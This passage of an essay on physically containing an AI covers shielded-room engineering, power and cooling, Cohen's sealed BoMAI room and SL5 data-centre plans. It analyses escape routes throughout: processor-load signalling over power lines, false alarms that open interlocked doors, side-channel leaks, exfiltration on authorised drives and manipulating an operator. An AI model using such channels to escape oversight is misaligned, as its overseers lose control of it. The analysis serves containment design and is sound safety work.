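Suppose a room needs 100 dB of shielding at 10 GHz and the builders want to bring in a fibre through a tube 1 cm in diameter. Here f/f_c is 0.57, so the loss is about 26 dB per diameter, and 100 dB requires a length of 3.8 cm. A length of 5 cm would give about 130 dB, leaving a margin for poor workmanship. The same 5 cm tube provides only about 40 dB at 17 GHz and almost nothing at 60 GHz, a band that some short-range Wi-Fi equipment uses. A 2 mm bore, still several times the width of a coated fibre, raises the cutoff to 88 GHz, and a 1 cm length would provide over 100 dB at 60 GHz.

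A wire is one of two things that can ruin the tube. A conductor running down the middle turns the tube into a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff and carries every frequency from zero up. NAVFAC therefore forbids all conductors inside these tubes, including the metal strands that strengthen many fibre cables. The US Department of Defense's standard for protecting military communications sites, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998, since revised), requires builders to fill or cap the tubes meant for fibre so that nobody pushes a wire through by accident. Someone inside the cage could also defeat it deliberately by pushing a wire through an uncapped tube.

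The other is water, which makes radio waves about nine times shorter than they are in air, so they fit through a narrower pipe. Filling the 1 cm tube with water lowers its cutoff from 17.6 GHz to about 2 GHz, below the main Wi-Fi band. The water absorbs some of the signal, but a designer who used the formula for air would still badly overestimate how much the tube weakens it. NAVFAC requires a specific design for any tube that contains fluid. One remedy is to split the flow among a bundle of narrower metal pipes. Plastic hose has to change to metal pipe before it reaches the wall, because the metal forms the waveguide.

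### Vents

A ventilation duct is too wide to be below cutoff at any useful frequency, so builders fill the opening with a honeycomb, a block of many small tubes. Air flows through all of them, and each tube blocks radio by itself. A cell 5 mm across and 25 mm deep has a cutoff of about 35 GHz, and its depth of five diameters gives roughly 160 dB of attenuation at 1 GHz. The honeycomb also resists airflow and collects dust that must be cleaned out. NAVFAC limits the pressure drop to a tenth of an inch of water (25 pascals) at an air speed of 5 metres per second, and requires access doors in the ducts for maintenance.

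A vent could meet either of two military standards and still let a computer behind it use Wi-Fi. NAVFAC allows vent cells up to 100 mm across the diagonal if they are at least five times as long. Such cells easily provide 100 dB of attenuation at 1 GHz, the highest frequency its requirement covers. But a square cell of that size has a cutoff of about 2.1 GHz, so Wi-Fi at 2.4 GHz passes through. The Department of Defense requires a cutoff of at least 1.5 GHz and 80 dB of attenuation at 1 GHz, which permits a round tube almost 12 cm in diameter. These limits make sense for protection against a nuclear pulse, which has little energy above 1 GHz.

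### Optical fibre

Electrical data cables are hard to shield because they have to carry the same frequencies the room has to block. Fibre avoids this problem because it carries infrared light at around 200 terahertz, thousands of times above the cutoff of any practical waveguide, and the glass does not conduct. The Department of Defense therefore requires sites to convert all standard voice and data lines to fibre outside the shield and bring them through the wall in waveguides.

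Fibre cable hardly weakens a room's radio shielding. NAVSEA's *Electromagnetic effects* (2005), a requirement from the US Navy's ship-systems command, permits fibre cable in a shielded enclosure only if the enclosure still provides at least 100 dB of shielding up to 1 GHz and 60 dB at 10 GHz with the cable in place. The requirement covers only radio waves, so it does not stop data leaving as light through the fibre. Commercial equipment sends hundreds of gigabits per second down a single fibre. At 400 gigabits per second, a terabyte would leave the room in 20 seconds.

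A perfect Faraday cage can therefore have a fast, open internet connection. A 100 dB certificate is good evidence about radio leakage, but it doesn't show that the room has an air gap. The sites that these military standards cover are meant to stay connected. The Department of Defense describes them as nodes in a network that has to keep working during and after an attack. A room for containing an AI is meant to be cut off, so copying the whole military design would include a link that defeats the room's purpose.

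### Doors

A shielded door needs metal contact around its whole edge every time it closes. The usual solution is finger stock, a strip of springy metal, often beryllium copper, cut into many narrow fingers that press against the opposite surface and divide one long gap into many short ones. In NAVFAC's design for swinging doors, a brass blade on the edge of the door slides between two rows of fingers in a recess. This arrangement protects the fingers from damage and makes the gap deep enough to act partly as a waveguide below cutoff. A lever closes at least three latches to press the parts together evenly.

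Sliding doors can use air pressure instead of fingers. The air, nominally at 250 kilopascals, pushes the door panel against a conducting strip at least 75 mm wide around the frame. These doors have a label warning people not to paint the strip, because paint would insulate the door from its frame.

A shielded door gives no protection while it is open, so military facilities use a vestibule with a shielded door at each end and an interlock that stops both from opening at once. The vestibule can also act as a waveguide. A corridor 1 metre wide and 2.1 metres high has a cutoff of about 70 MHz, so it blocks low frequencies even with the doors open, but the Department of Defense requires it to be at least five times as long as its diagonal, or nearly 12 metres. Phone and Wi-Fi signals are far above 70 MHz and pass through freely unless a door is closed.

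Safety rules limit how strictly interlocked doors can confine what is inside. NAVFAC requires a manual override for emergencies and an interlock that unlocks if its power fails. An alarm sounds while both doors are open, at 45 decibels or more from 3 metres away, about as loud as quiet conversation. People in the room need these provisions, but they also allow a fire, or a convincing false alarm, to leave both doors open at once and breach the shield. An unoccupied room could have stricter doors.

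### Wires and filters

A wire that passes through a hole in the shield picks up signals on one side and radiates them on the other, however small the hole. NAVFAC requires a filter on every conductor that crosses the shield, including those for power, lighting, telephones, alarms, antennas, and heating and ventilation controls. Each phase of the power supply needs its own filter, and so does the neutral wire.

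A power filter combines inductors, which are coils in line with the wire, and capacitors, which connect the wire to the metal of the shield. As the frequency rises, the inductors resist current more and the capacitors conduct better, so the filter diverts high-frequency signals into the shield and lets the low-frequency mains current through. One inductor and one capacitor form a stage whose loss grows by about 40 dB each time the frequency goes up tenfold. If the stage starts to work at 1.4 kHz, it provides around 40 dB at 14 kHz, and three such stages in a row could provide the 100 dB that NAVFAC normally requires from 14 kHz to 1 GHz. The filter sits in a steel box with a metal partition that keeps signals from passing directly from the incoming wires to the outgoing ones.

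According to NAVFAC, the usual military test checks a filter under load only between 100 kHz and 20 MHz. Filters that have also passed under full load at lower frequencies are typically two to three times as heavy.

A power-line filter can't block everything, because it has to let the mains current through. That current alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and a change in the computer's power consumption that takes a tenth of a second is slower than that, so it passes through almost unchanged. Software could therefore send a slow signal through even a 100 dB filter by varying the processor's workload.

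The metal pipes, called conduits, that hold a secure room's wires can also conduct information out of it. For rooms covered by TEMPEST, the US National Security Agency's programme against eavesdropping on stray emissions, NAVFAC requires each metal conduit to have a non-metallic section at least 15 cm long, within 5 cm of the outside of the shield.

The Department of Defense prefers few penetrations to many good filters. Its design goals are fewer than 20 pipes, fewer than 10 vents, no more than two feeds from the public power supply, and at most 20 data lines that builders cannot convert to fibre.

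### How much shielding, and at which frequencies

Engineers usually measure a room's shielding effectiveness using IEEE 299, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They place a transmitter and a receiver a set distance apart and take measurements first with no wall between them, then with one. The method covers enclosures at least 2 metres long in every dimension and frequencies from 9 kHz to 18 GHz, with possible extensions down to 50 Hz and up to 100 GHz (IEEE, 2006). The IEEE now lists the standard as inactive, although specifications still refer to it. The standard sets no pass mark, and the room's owner chooses the test frequencies (IEEE, 2007), so saying a room "meets IEEE 299" means little without a list of frequencies and results.

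Other documents set the pass marks. American agencies handle secret intelligence in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, or SCIFs, which are built to a directive known as ICD 705. The current rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* reports that ICD 705 sets no figure for radio shielding. A stricter shielding standard, NSA 94-106, is not public, but the same article reports that it requires 100 dB at 10 GHz.

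| Requirement | What it applies to | Frequency | Minimum shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVFAC, default values | Magnetic fields | 14 kHz | 20 dB |
| | | 1 MHz | 100 dB |
| | Electric fields and radio waves | 14 kHz to 1 GHz | 100 dB |
| Department of Defense | Tubes for pipes, air and fibre | 1 GHz | 80 dB |
| NAVSEA | Enclosures with fibre cable | Up to 1 GHz | 100 dB |
| | | 10 GHz | 60 dB |
| NSA 94-106 | Rooms for secret information | 10 GHz | 100 dB |
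| ICD 705 | SCIFs | None | None |

NAVFAC's magnetic requirement rises in a straight line between 14 kHz and 1 MHz, which allows for the fact that metal walls block low-frequency magnetic fields poorly. NAVFAC requires nothing below 14 kHz, so a room can pass and still leak low-frequency magnetic signals from a processor. Only the table's 10 GHz figures are much use for judging how well a room blocks Wi-Fi and modern mobile phone signals.

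For a 0.1-watt Wi-Fi transmitter, 100 dB of shielding is more than enough. The wall lets 10 picowatts through. Over the first metre outside, the signal spreads out, so a simple antenna collects 40 dB less than that, about a thousandth of what a good receiver needs. A large antenna close to the wall could recover some of that loss, which is a reason to keep the public well away from the building.

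### Finding the leaks

Leaks are local, so a single measurement through the middle of a wall gives almost no indication of how well the whole room is shielded. NAVFAC requires test points every 3 metres along the seams, at every corner of the room, at the corners and handle of each door, and around each filter and vent. For radio waves, the two antennas stand on opposite sides of the wall, each 30 cm from it. After each fixed reading, the tester takes the receiving antenna off its stand and moves it around near the wall to look for hot spots, then repeats the process with the transmitting antenna rotated 90 degrees. The prescribed frequency ranges are 100 to 400 MHz and 900 to 1,000 MHz.

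Finding flaws in welds requires a more precise tool, a leak detector, which drives a current at about 100 kHz through the outside of the shield while someone inside runs a hand-held probe along every weld. The current stays on the outer surface where the weld is sound, but a crack lets some of its magnetic field through, and the probe can locate the crack to within 6 mm. NAVFAC requires a repair wherever the reading jumps by more than 10 dB. Builders have to lay the wires for testing the floor before they pour the concrete, because nobody can reach the underside afterwards.

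The tests take place during construction, after the builders complete the shield, and again when the building is ready for use. The last round matters most because other trades have worked on the building since the previous one.

In Compliance Magazine compares a room built to NSA 94-106 with a SCIF whose walls followed ICD 705. The SCIF exceeded the directive's requirements, with radio-shielded doors, filters, honeycomb vents, waveguides for the plumbing, and shielding on the floor and ceiling. Even so, its shielding was on average at least 55 dB worse than the NSA room's at comparable frequencies, and up to 80 dB worse at some points. A difference of 55 dB means that about 300,000 times as much power gets through. The SCIF was tested before workers put up the final layer of drywall, whose screws go through the shielding foil, so the finished room was probably even worse.

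The comparison involves only two rooms, and the SCIF's target was 10 to 30 dB, so it did not necessarily fail. It also had windows, which typically limit a room to 40 to 80 dB at 10 GHz. But the article's other causes are ordinary building practices. Contractors hang pipes and ducts from the ceiling on threaded rods, which can put hundreds or thousands of holes in the shield. Some projects filter every power line but leave the data lines unfiltered because they come up through the floor. Security and shielding can also conflict at the door, where fitting an approved high-security lock usually means modifying it, which voids its rating. The solution is two doors, one for the lock and soundproofing and another to block radio waves.

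### Wear, corrosion and building work

The best published measurements of ageing doors date from 1981, when Roy Axford of the US Army's Construction Engineering Research Laboratory tested one door with a metal-mesh gasket and two with finger stock, one of which had a knife edge. The makers had specified at least 80 dB of shielding from 150 kHz to 10 GHz for all three. *Study of EMI/RFI Seals on Shielded-Enclosure Personnel Access Doors* (Axford, 1982) reports that, as delivered, only the knife-edge door reached 80 dB at every test point, and it did so only at 200 kHz.

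Axford then cleaned the contacts and left the doors without maintenance for four months, from June to October. People opened each door once or twice a week, perhaps 20 to 40 times in all, which is hardly enough to wear out the metal. At 200 kHz, the average shielding of every door fell, and most test points lost 10 dB or more. The mesh had permanently deformed and no longer pressed firmly against the frame, and a residue had built up on the finger stock.

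Cleaning and lubricating the finger-stock doors brought them back to well above 80 dB at every point, so they had no lasting damage. In an earlier test on one of them, cleaning alone had raised the average to 80 dB at 200 kHz, and a conductive lubricant had raised it to 104 dB. At 2.5 GHz, close to Wi-Fi frequencies, the benefit was less clear, and the lubricant did little at most points. Axford concluded that the recommended maintenance improved shielding dependably only up to 80 dB. Three doors and one four-month trial are too few to establish a general rate of decline, but the results show that after a single summer, even a lightly used door can let through ten times as much power as before.

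NAVFAC requires evidence that a door design has survived 100,000 openings without breaking or bending out of shape, along with shielding tests before and after. Manufacturers can finish those openings long before the contacts tarnish, so the tests don't show how much shielding a door loses to tarnish.

Seams also leak more as they age. The same Army laboratory reported in 1981 that rooms made of bolted panels lost 15 to 20 dB of shielding in three years, even under ideal laboratory conditions. Many such panels have a wooden core, which swells and shrinks with moisture until the bolted joints loosen, and the bare metal at the joints develops a poorly conducting oxide film. NAVFAC recommends continuous welding for rooms that need 100 dB over a long life.

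More recent experiments by He, Zhang and colleagues, reported in *Effect of Corrosion on Electromagnetic Shielding Effectiveness of Enclosures with Gasketed Seams*, confirm that corrosion significantly reduces the shielding of gasketed enclosures. In their tests, electrically conductive rubber held up better than finger stock. Axford judged finger stock the most durable, but had compared it only with metal mesh. The newer result is more relevant to a room that is near the sea or has water cooling.

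Later building work can quickly weaken a room's shielding. By the slot rule, a 2 cm hole for a plastic pipe reduces a thin wall's shielding to about 10 dB at 2.4 GHz. A metal pipe or cable through the same hole would be worse because it would also carry lower frequencies. The Department of Defense requires a new test of the affected area whenever someone adds a penetration, or breaches and repairs the shield.

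It also requires a built-in means of checking for leaks, because normal operation may not reveal the shield's condition. A contained computer would run as before even if the door seal were dirty or someone had run a new cable through the wall. The owners would need to measure leakage regularly at the frequencies they are worried about, including those above 1 GHz that the military tests leave out.

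## Supplying power, cooling and access to a sealed computer

An AI cluster inside a shield needs electricity, cooling and repairs for as long as it runs. According to University of Georgia (2025), a data centre normally depends on the local utility, on-site backup generators, chillers, cooling towers and units that blow cool air past the servers. Most of this equipment can stand outside the shield, but the shield still has to let electricity in and heat out, and allow access for repairs.

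### Removing 100 megawatts of heat

A cluster that draws 100 megawatts (MW) is large but no longer unusual. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) draws on a list of more than 350 campuses, announced since early 2021, that would each need more than that. Practically all of the electricity turns into heat. If water carries the heat away and warms by 10 °C in the process, the flow has to be

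100,000,000 W / (4,186 J per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 2,400 kg per second

or about 2.4 cubic metres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in 17 minutes. At 2 metres a second, a common speed in large pipes, this takes one pipe 1.2 metres across to bring in cold water and another to take out warm water.

An open pipe that wide is a serious hole in a shield. If it were full of air, it would act as a waveguide with a cutoff of about 140 MHz. Water lowers the cutoff to about 16 MHz, so signals in the FM radio band can travel along the pipe, losing less than 1 dB per metre if the water is clean. Wi-Fi is less of a problem because water absorbs well over 100 dB per metre at 2.4 GHz, so a few metres of metal pipe will stop the signal if the pipe always runs full.

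Builders therefore mainly need to block the lower frequencies, which they can do by splitting the flow among many small holes. They could put a steel plate across each pipe, about 1.5 metres wide and 5 cm thick, with about 15,000 holes, each 1 cm wide. Each hole would have a cutoff near 2 GHz and a loss of over 130 dB at 1 GHz. The plate would add little to the work of the pumps, but small holes clog, so somebody would have to keep cleaning the strainers in front of them.

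A heat exchanger can cool the computer without leaving holes in the shield, because metal conducts heat while blocking radio. Water from outside runs through metal tubes, and the computer's cooling water flows around them without leaving the room. Tube walls welded to the shield without gaps become part of it. To remove 100 MW of heat with a temperature difference of 5 °C between the two flows, the tubes would need a total surface of very roughly 10,000 square metres. All of this metal would have to stay free of cracks, but a crack would also leak water, which makes it easier to find than most faults in a shield.

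Air is a much worse choice, because carrying away the same heat with the same rise in temperature would take about 8,300 cubic metres of air a second. At the 5 metres a second that NAVFAC uses to rate its honeycomb vents, the intake and the outlet would each need a square of honeycomb 40 metres on a side. Fans can still cool parts of the servers if they pass the heat to water inside the room, so that only the air people breathe has to cross the shield.

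The largest sites need about ten times as much cooling. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, was the largest in operation in September 2026, with about 946 MW of power for its computers. By November the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) still ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. If the cooling water warmed by 10 °C, Colossus 2 would need about 23 cubic metres a second and New Carlisle about 25, more than a third of the average flow of the Thames as it reaches London. Nothing in the physics rules out a shield at this scale, but it would need about ten pairs of the pipes described above.

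### Grid power and on-site generation

A 100 MW supply can cross the shield at high or low voltage. At 33,000 volts, each of the three phases carries about 1,750 amperes and three conductors are enough, but the filters must withstand the full voltage. At 415 volts, the current is about 139,000 amperes per phase, which would take more than 400 filters rated at 1,000 amperes each. Every filter gives an installer another chance to make a mistake, so high voltage is preferable if a manufacturer can build the filters for it.

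Neither arrangement stops slow changes in the computer's power use from reaching the grid. Batteries or a flywheel between the computer and the grid can smooth out the shorter changes. A bank of heaters that switches on whenever the processors are idle would hide the longer ones too, but the owners would then pay for 100 MW around the clock.

Many AI developers want their own power stations anyway, partly because they can be built quickly. Uptime Intelligence reports that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts with off-grid power, while smaller ones combine the grid with some on-site generation. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the company Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) estimate that a site could quickly build 3 to 5 gigawatts of capacity with large gas turbines if the government waived environmental rules, but they add that turbines were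 already sold out.

A nearby turbine barely improves the shielding, because its power still comes through the wall on metal conductors. It does shorten the path a signal can take, since the cable ends on the owners' property, and it leaves no power company with a record of the computer's consumption. Eliminating the conductors through the wall requires putting the generator inside the shield, which then needs openings for the generator.

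| Source of 100 MW | What crosses the shield | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, with filters | Three conductors at 33,000 volts | Slow signals can leave the site |
| Gas turbine outside the shield | The same conductors | Slow signals reach the generator, inside the fence |
| Gas turbine inside the shield | About 5 kg of gas and 250 kg of air a second going in, and hot exhaust coming out | Honeycomb that survives the exhaust; fire in a sealed building |
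| Nuclear reactor inside the shield | Cooling water for about 200 MW of extra heat | Licensing, staff and years of construction |

The turbine figures are based on converting 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, and the reactor figure on converting a third. The turbine's air intake would need about 40 square metres of honeycomb, far less than air cooling would. But for a large cluster, a generator outside the shield and inside the fence, with good filters and a steady load, looks more practical than putting either machine inside the shield. A single computer can run for hours on a battery, which needs no opening in the shield.

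### Michael Cohen's sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the most thorough published proposal for a sealed room, which holds one small computer and one human operator. The computer would run BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical learning algorithm that works in episodes and chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. The operator reads BoMAI's text on a screen, types replies, and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and every remaining step scores zero.

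BoMAI gains nothing by influencing the outside world, because the episode's rewards are already fixed by the time the operator can leave and act on its behalf. Unlike most boxes, which are meant to hold an AI that may have an incentive to escape, this one is meant to remove that incentive.

The proof shows that BoMAI probably stops seeking outside power after enough episodes, and it rests on an assumption about how much memory different models of the world require. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments. BoMAI would also need an impossible amount of computing power, and a later paper on the same algorithm, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still calls it "not practical".

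The argument also depends on the room. The 2019 paper states, "As long as the door is closed, information cannot leave the room." In an online discussion, one reader pointed out that this is a requirement for the builders to meet, and that the paper should not appear to take it for granted. If a message could get out in the middle of an episode, help could arrive before the rewards were settled, and BoMAI would have a reason to seek it. Cohen responded to doubts about the room by describing a design in detail. From the inside outwards, it has five layers:

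1. The operator sits in an airtight glass box, with clothes and almost nothing else.
2. A vacuum surrounds the glass.
3. A concrete box surrounds the vacuum. Its inner wall holds the computer, the power supply and a screen that the operator can see through the glass.
4. A second vacuum surrounds this box.
5. A second concrete box surrounds everything, with a Faraday cage around it.

Airtight doors lead through each layer. Instead of using a keyboard, the operator types by reaching up to block laser beams that shine through the glass box. A few dozen beams would be enough, and if each character required blocking two at once, the layout could resemble an ordinary keyboard. Blocking one further beam, the exit button, ends the episode, disarms the explosives, fills both vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

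Each vacuum contains a pressure sensor. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and sets off explosives that destroy the whole installation. Cohen reasons that information can travel only by moving matter, by light (including radio) or by gravitational waves. Matter cannot leave the glass box without letting air into the vacuum, and the Faraday cage blocks light. Cohen would also calculate how much energy is available to the person inside and generate enough random noise outside to drown out any faint sound or gravitational signal that energy could produce. A sound meter in the inner wall could also set off the explosives.

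### Objections to the room

One critic in the discussion replied that the tools in the box include a computer as well as the operator's body and clothes. Something has to power the computer, cool the room and keep the air fresh, and if any of that equipment is outside, its connections are ways out. Cohen answered that the computer and power supply are inside the inner concrete wall, that ice on the floor could cool the room, and that an oxygen tank could go in too. Capping the computer's power would limit the noise it could make.

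This reply mostly works for a small computer. A person gives off about 100 watts, so 9 kg of melting ice would absorb the heat of an eight-hour session. Oxygen is less urgent than Cohen's answer suggests, because exhaled carbon dioxide becomes a problem first. A canister of absorbent would remove the carbon dioxide. A battery of a few tens of kilograms could run a 500-watt computer for that long. The computer's heat can also escape, because thermal radiation crosses a vacuum. If the inner concrete box is 3 metres on a side and 10 °C warmer than the outer one, it radiates about 2.7 kilowatts across the gap.

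The reply fails for the hardware that runs current AI. One modern rack of AI processors draws about 130 kilowatts. The inner box, which also holds the operator, would have to be at about 220 °C to radiate that much heat across the vacuum. Anything larger than a few desktop computers would need pipes through both vacuums, which would bring back the problems the vacuums are meant to solve.

The critic's other main objection was that an escape route can be proved impossible only under a particular theory of physics, and a superintelligent AI might understand physics better than its builders do. Cohen agreed that the proof would rest on an assumption about physics, but thought it extremely likely that a human or an isolated computer with limited energy has no other way to send a signal. If scientists discovered one, the owners could shut BoMAI down or change the room, though Cohen conceded that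 this would not help if BoMAI discovered it first. Cohen also conceded that it had been hasty to say earlier that an unknown channel would be harmless if no human was listening, because such a channel might move matter directly.

No design can fully rule out leaks through undiscovered physics, but this is probably not the most important objection. Physicists have looked hard for new effects at everyday energies. Sensitive balances, for example, have ruled out new forces as strong as gravity between ordinary objects down to separations of less than a tenth of a millimetre. Mistakes in applying known physics are much more likely. Cohen, for example, mistakenly states that light cannot leave the Faraday cage, when an ordinary copper cage hardly weakens magnetic fields that change once a second. The inner concrete box, which would weigh about 20 tonnes, also needs supports, which would carry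 vibration across the vacuum. Magnetic alloy would reduce the first leak and soft mounts the second, but Cohen's argument requires both leaks to be negligible.

The critic also said that trying to outsmart a superintelligent AI is generally a bad idea. Cohen replied that relying on a proof of physical impossibility is not the same as trying to outsmart anyone. This is fair in theory, but a proof about an ideal room gives little assurance about a real one, whose seals and welds depend on how well people made them.

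Finally, the critic doubted that the room was necessary, because an AI needs a secure box only if it wants to leave. An AI that cannot leave does not need to be safe, though it won't be very useful. But BoMAI's indifference to the outside world depends on a working box. The critic was right that the box need not be perfect, as long as BoMAI expects to earn more reward by pleasing or manipulating the operator than by trying to escape.

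The explosives may be the weakest part of the design, because a false alarm would kill the operator. Normal air pressure inside the glass box would push outwards on each side with a force of about 50 tonnes, and a cracked pane or worn door seal would raise the pressure in the surrounding vacuum just as an escape attempt would. Concrete also slowly gives off water vapour, which would spoil the vacuum unless the builders lined the concrete with metal. Since an alarm is likely to be false, erasing the memory and cutting the power would be a more reasonable response.

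### What security plans propose for AI data centres

Proposals for real AI data centres are mostly meant to keep thieves out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, defined Security Level 5 (SL5) as protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Harris and Harris summarise SL5 as including a completely isolated network for storing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI), hardware that cannot use most forms of communication, frequent inspection of devices, and measures such as added noise to hide stray signals.

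Harris and Harris would add standard defences against eavesdropping on emissions, including shielding and Faraday cages, guarded zones around sensitive areas, optical fibre in place of copper, and a minimum distance between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment. They recommend remote sites for research and say that designers have to plan many of these measures from the start, because existing data centres probably cannot be converted. They also think some states may be able to steal model weights directly through emissions. They interviewed more than 100 specialists but blacked out the passages that might support this claim, so outsiders can't assess it.

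Laboratory experiments have shown that information can leave isolated machines through physical side effects other than ordinary radio, so radio shielding alone would not be enough. Current AI hardware is likely poorly defended against attacks that measure its emissions, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The most specific public requirements are in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft that applies the American rules for secret intelligence rooms to AI data centres. It requires radio shielding around every area with access to protected models, dedicated equipment to stop outsiders from analysing the power line, and complete walls, floors and ceilings with no gaps at the utility openings. It forbids wireless devices and, in general, windows. Inside this perimeter,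 the machines that hold the weights need shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, which reportedly requires 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz.

Shielded racks that meet the specification may be hard to buy off the shelf. ETS-Lindgren (2026), a maker of shielding equipment, offers a single-rack cabinet with 80 dB of shielding from 30 MHz to 1 GHz, but only 60 dB at 10 GHz. At 10 GHz, the cabinet lets through 10,000 times as much power as the specification allows. Each cabinet around a 130-kilowatt rack would also need about 3 litres of cooling water a second, which would require about twenty of the 1 cm holes for water flowing in and another twenty for water flowing out.

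Shielding the whole hall needs fewer openings but much more welding. A 100 MW cluster has about 770 such racks, which might fit in a hall 80 metres long, 50 wide and 8 high. If built from sheets 1.2 by 2.4 metres, its shell would need about 10,000 square metres of steel and have about 12 km of seams. Under NAVFAC's rule of one test point every 3 metres, each test of the seams would take about 4,000 measurements.

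A cheaper approach is to accept some leakage. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes simple sheet-metal enclosures around groups of eight racks, with bends in the ducts, honeycomb vents, power filters, and jammers and sensors inside. The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. For a 100 MW cluster with about $3 billion of racks, the total would be $3 million to $15 million. The power filters would probably cost the most, while the steel sheet for one enclosure would cost only a few hundred dollars. These estimates are rough at best, because they come from three weeks of research and leave out guards and inspectors.

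MIRI disagrees with Harris and Harris about converting existing buildings largely because it sets an easier target. Its design would help inspectors check that a country is keeping an agreement on AI, and it tolerates a leak of a few kilobits per second. It does not aim for 100 dB of shielding, which would be difficult to reach with so much air, power and fibre going through the walls. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But the same leak could carry about 600 characters of text a second, far faster than anyone can read, so a contained AI could still use it to send instructions to the outside.

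The plans barely cover that danger. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against spies to overlap substantially with defences against an AI that tries to copy itself out, but their draft contains no measures designed specifically to stop such an AI. Harris and Harris think containment could stop a model from copying its weights out of the secure area and warn the developers of the attempt, although it would probably not hold a true superintelligence with its own goals for long.

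Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI developers, according to MATS (2026), a training programme for AI safety researchers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a more limited facility that runs only finished models, with fixed software, one-way data links and restricted physical access. RAND concludes that developers could build one now with proven technology, but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions would make it impractical for most users. A government that had already shielded an AI data centre would have little reason to announce it.

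### Staff, spare parts and devices

A person can carry data past a shield far faster than it would leak through. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Leaking the same model at 5 kilobits per second would take about 50 years.

The SL5 draft therefore has strict rules for entry. Thiergart and colleagues require a vestibule with interlocking doors at every entrance, and sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair technicians from suppliers, needs a constant escort who logs what they do. But the network link out of the area that holds the weights has a deliberately low limit, and larger transfers have to leave on encrypted physical media. If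 the aim is to contain an AI, those drives are an authorised channel out that is much faster than the network link.

Commenters on *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever* disagreed about whether such rules work in practice. One said that armed forces had been trying to solve the problem since the 1950s with only modest success, and that even organisations willing to shoot people have regular security breaches. Another replied that a better comparison would be the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which keeps dangerous microbes inside its laboratories while staff go in and out every day. That comparison suits containment better, since the danger is already inside, but it is not very reassuring, because staff mistakes can undermine containment even when the thing contained cannot plan an escape. In June 2014 the CDC found that it might have exposed dozens of its own staff to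 live anthrax, because one laboratory had sent out samples without making sure they were dead.

Doors also wear out with use. If 100 people enter and leave through the same door once a day, it opens 200 times a day and reaches the 100,000 openings of NAVFAC's endurance test in about 16 months. Repairs add to the traffic. A 100 MW cluster of current racks contains about 55,000 AI processors. If one in twenty fails each year, technicians have to replace seven or eight a day. Somebody has to inspect each new part that comes in, and each old part that goes out may contain data.

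The owners could avoid most of this by storing spare parts inside and destroying broken ones there, or by leaving broken processors in place. With no repairs and the same failure rate, more than three-quarters of the cluster's processors would still work after five years.

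## The orbits at L1 and L5

Broken processors in solar orbit would normally be left in place, because nobody would be there to replace them. The machine would also have to stay roughly where its owners put it. Without a working engine, it would drift away from L1 within months, whereas objects near L5 tend to stay there. People often describe all Lagrange points as natural parking places, and NASA (2009) calls all five gravitational wells where drifting material gathers, but that description roughly fits L5 and does not fit L1.

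### Five places where forces balance

Lagrange points exist wherever two large bodies circle each other and a third, much smaller one moves under their gravity. *The Lagrange Points* (Cornish, 1998) finds them using a frame of reference that turns once a year, so that the Sun and the Earth stand still. In this frame, objects move as if two extra forces were acting on them. The centrifugal force pushes them away from the centre of rotation. The Coriolis force pushes a moving object sideways in proportion to its speed, so it has no effect on an object at rest. An object can therefore stay at rest wherever the Sun's gravity, the Earth's gravity and the centrifugal force add up to zero.

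This happens in five places. Three are on the line through the Sun and the Earth: L1 between them, L2 beyond the Earth, and L3 on the far side of the Sun. L4 and L5 are on the Earth's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of the planet and 60 degrees behind it, and each forms an equilateral triangle with the Sun and the Earth. Because an object at either point is equally far from both bodies, their pulls on it are proportional to their masses and together point at the Sun and Earth's common centre of mass. The combined pull is exactly strong enough to keep the object circling that centre once a year.

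The Sun would block every direct signal from L3 to Earth, so the owners of a machine there could talk to it only through a relay spacecraft somewhere else. The relay would restore the blocked link, removing the advantage that might make L3 seem the best of the five points for containment. NASA considers itself unlikely to find a use for L3 because it is always behind the Sun. L3 is only weakly unstable, with small errors taking about 150 years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), according to Cornish.

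### The distance to L1

An object closer to the Sun than the Earth would normally take less than a year to go round, and would pull ahead of the planet. At L1 the Earth's gravity prevents this by cancelling part of the Sun's. Let M and m be the masses of the Sun and the Earth, R the distance between them, r the distance from the Earth to L1, and G the gravitational constant. For each kilogram of the object, the balance is

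GM/(R − r)² − Gm/r² = GM(R − r)/R³

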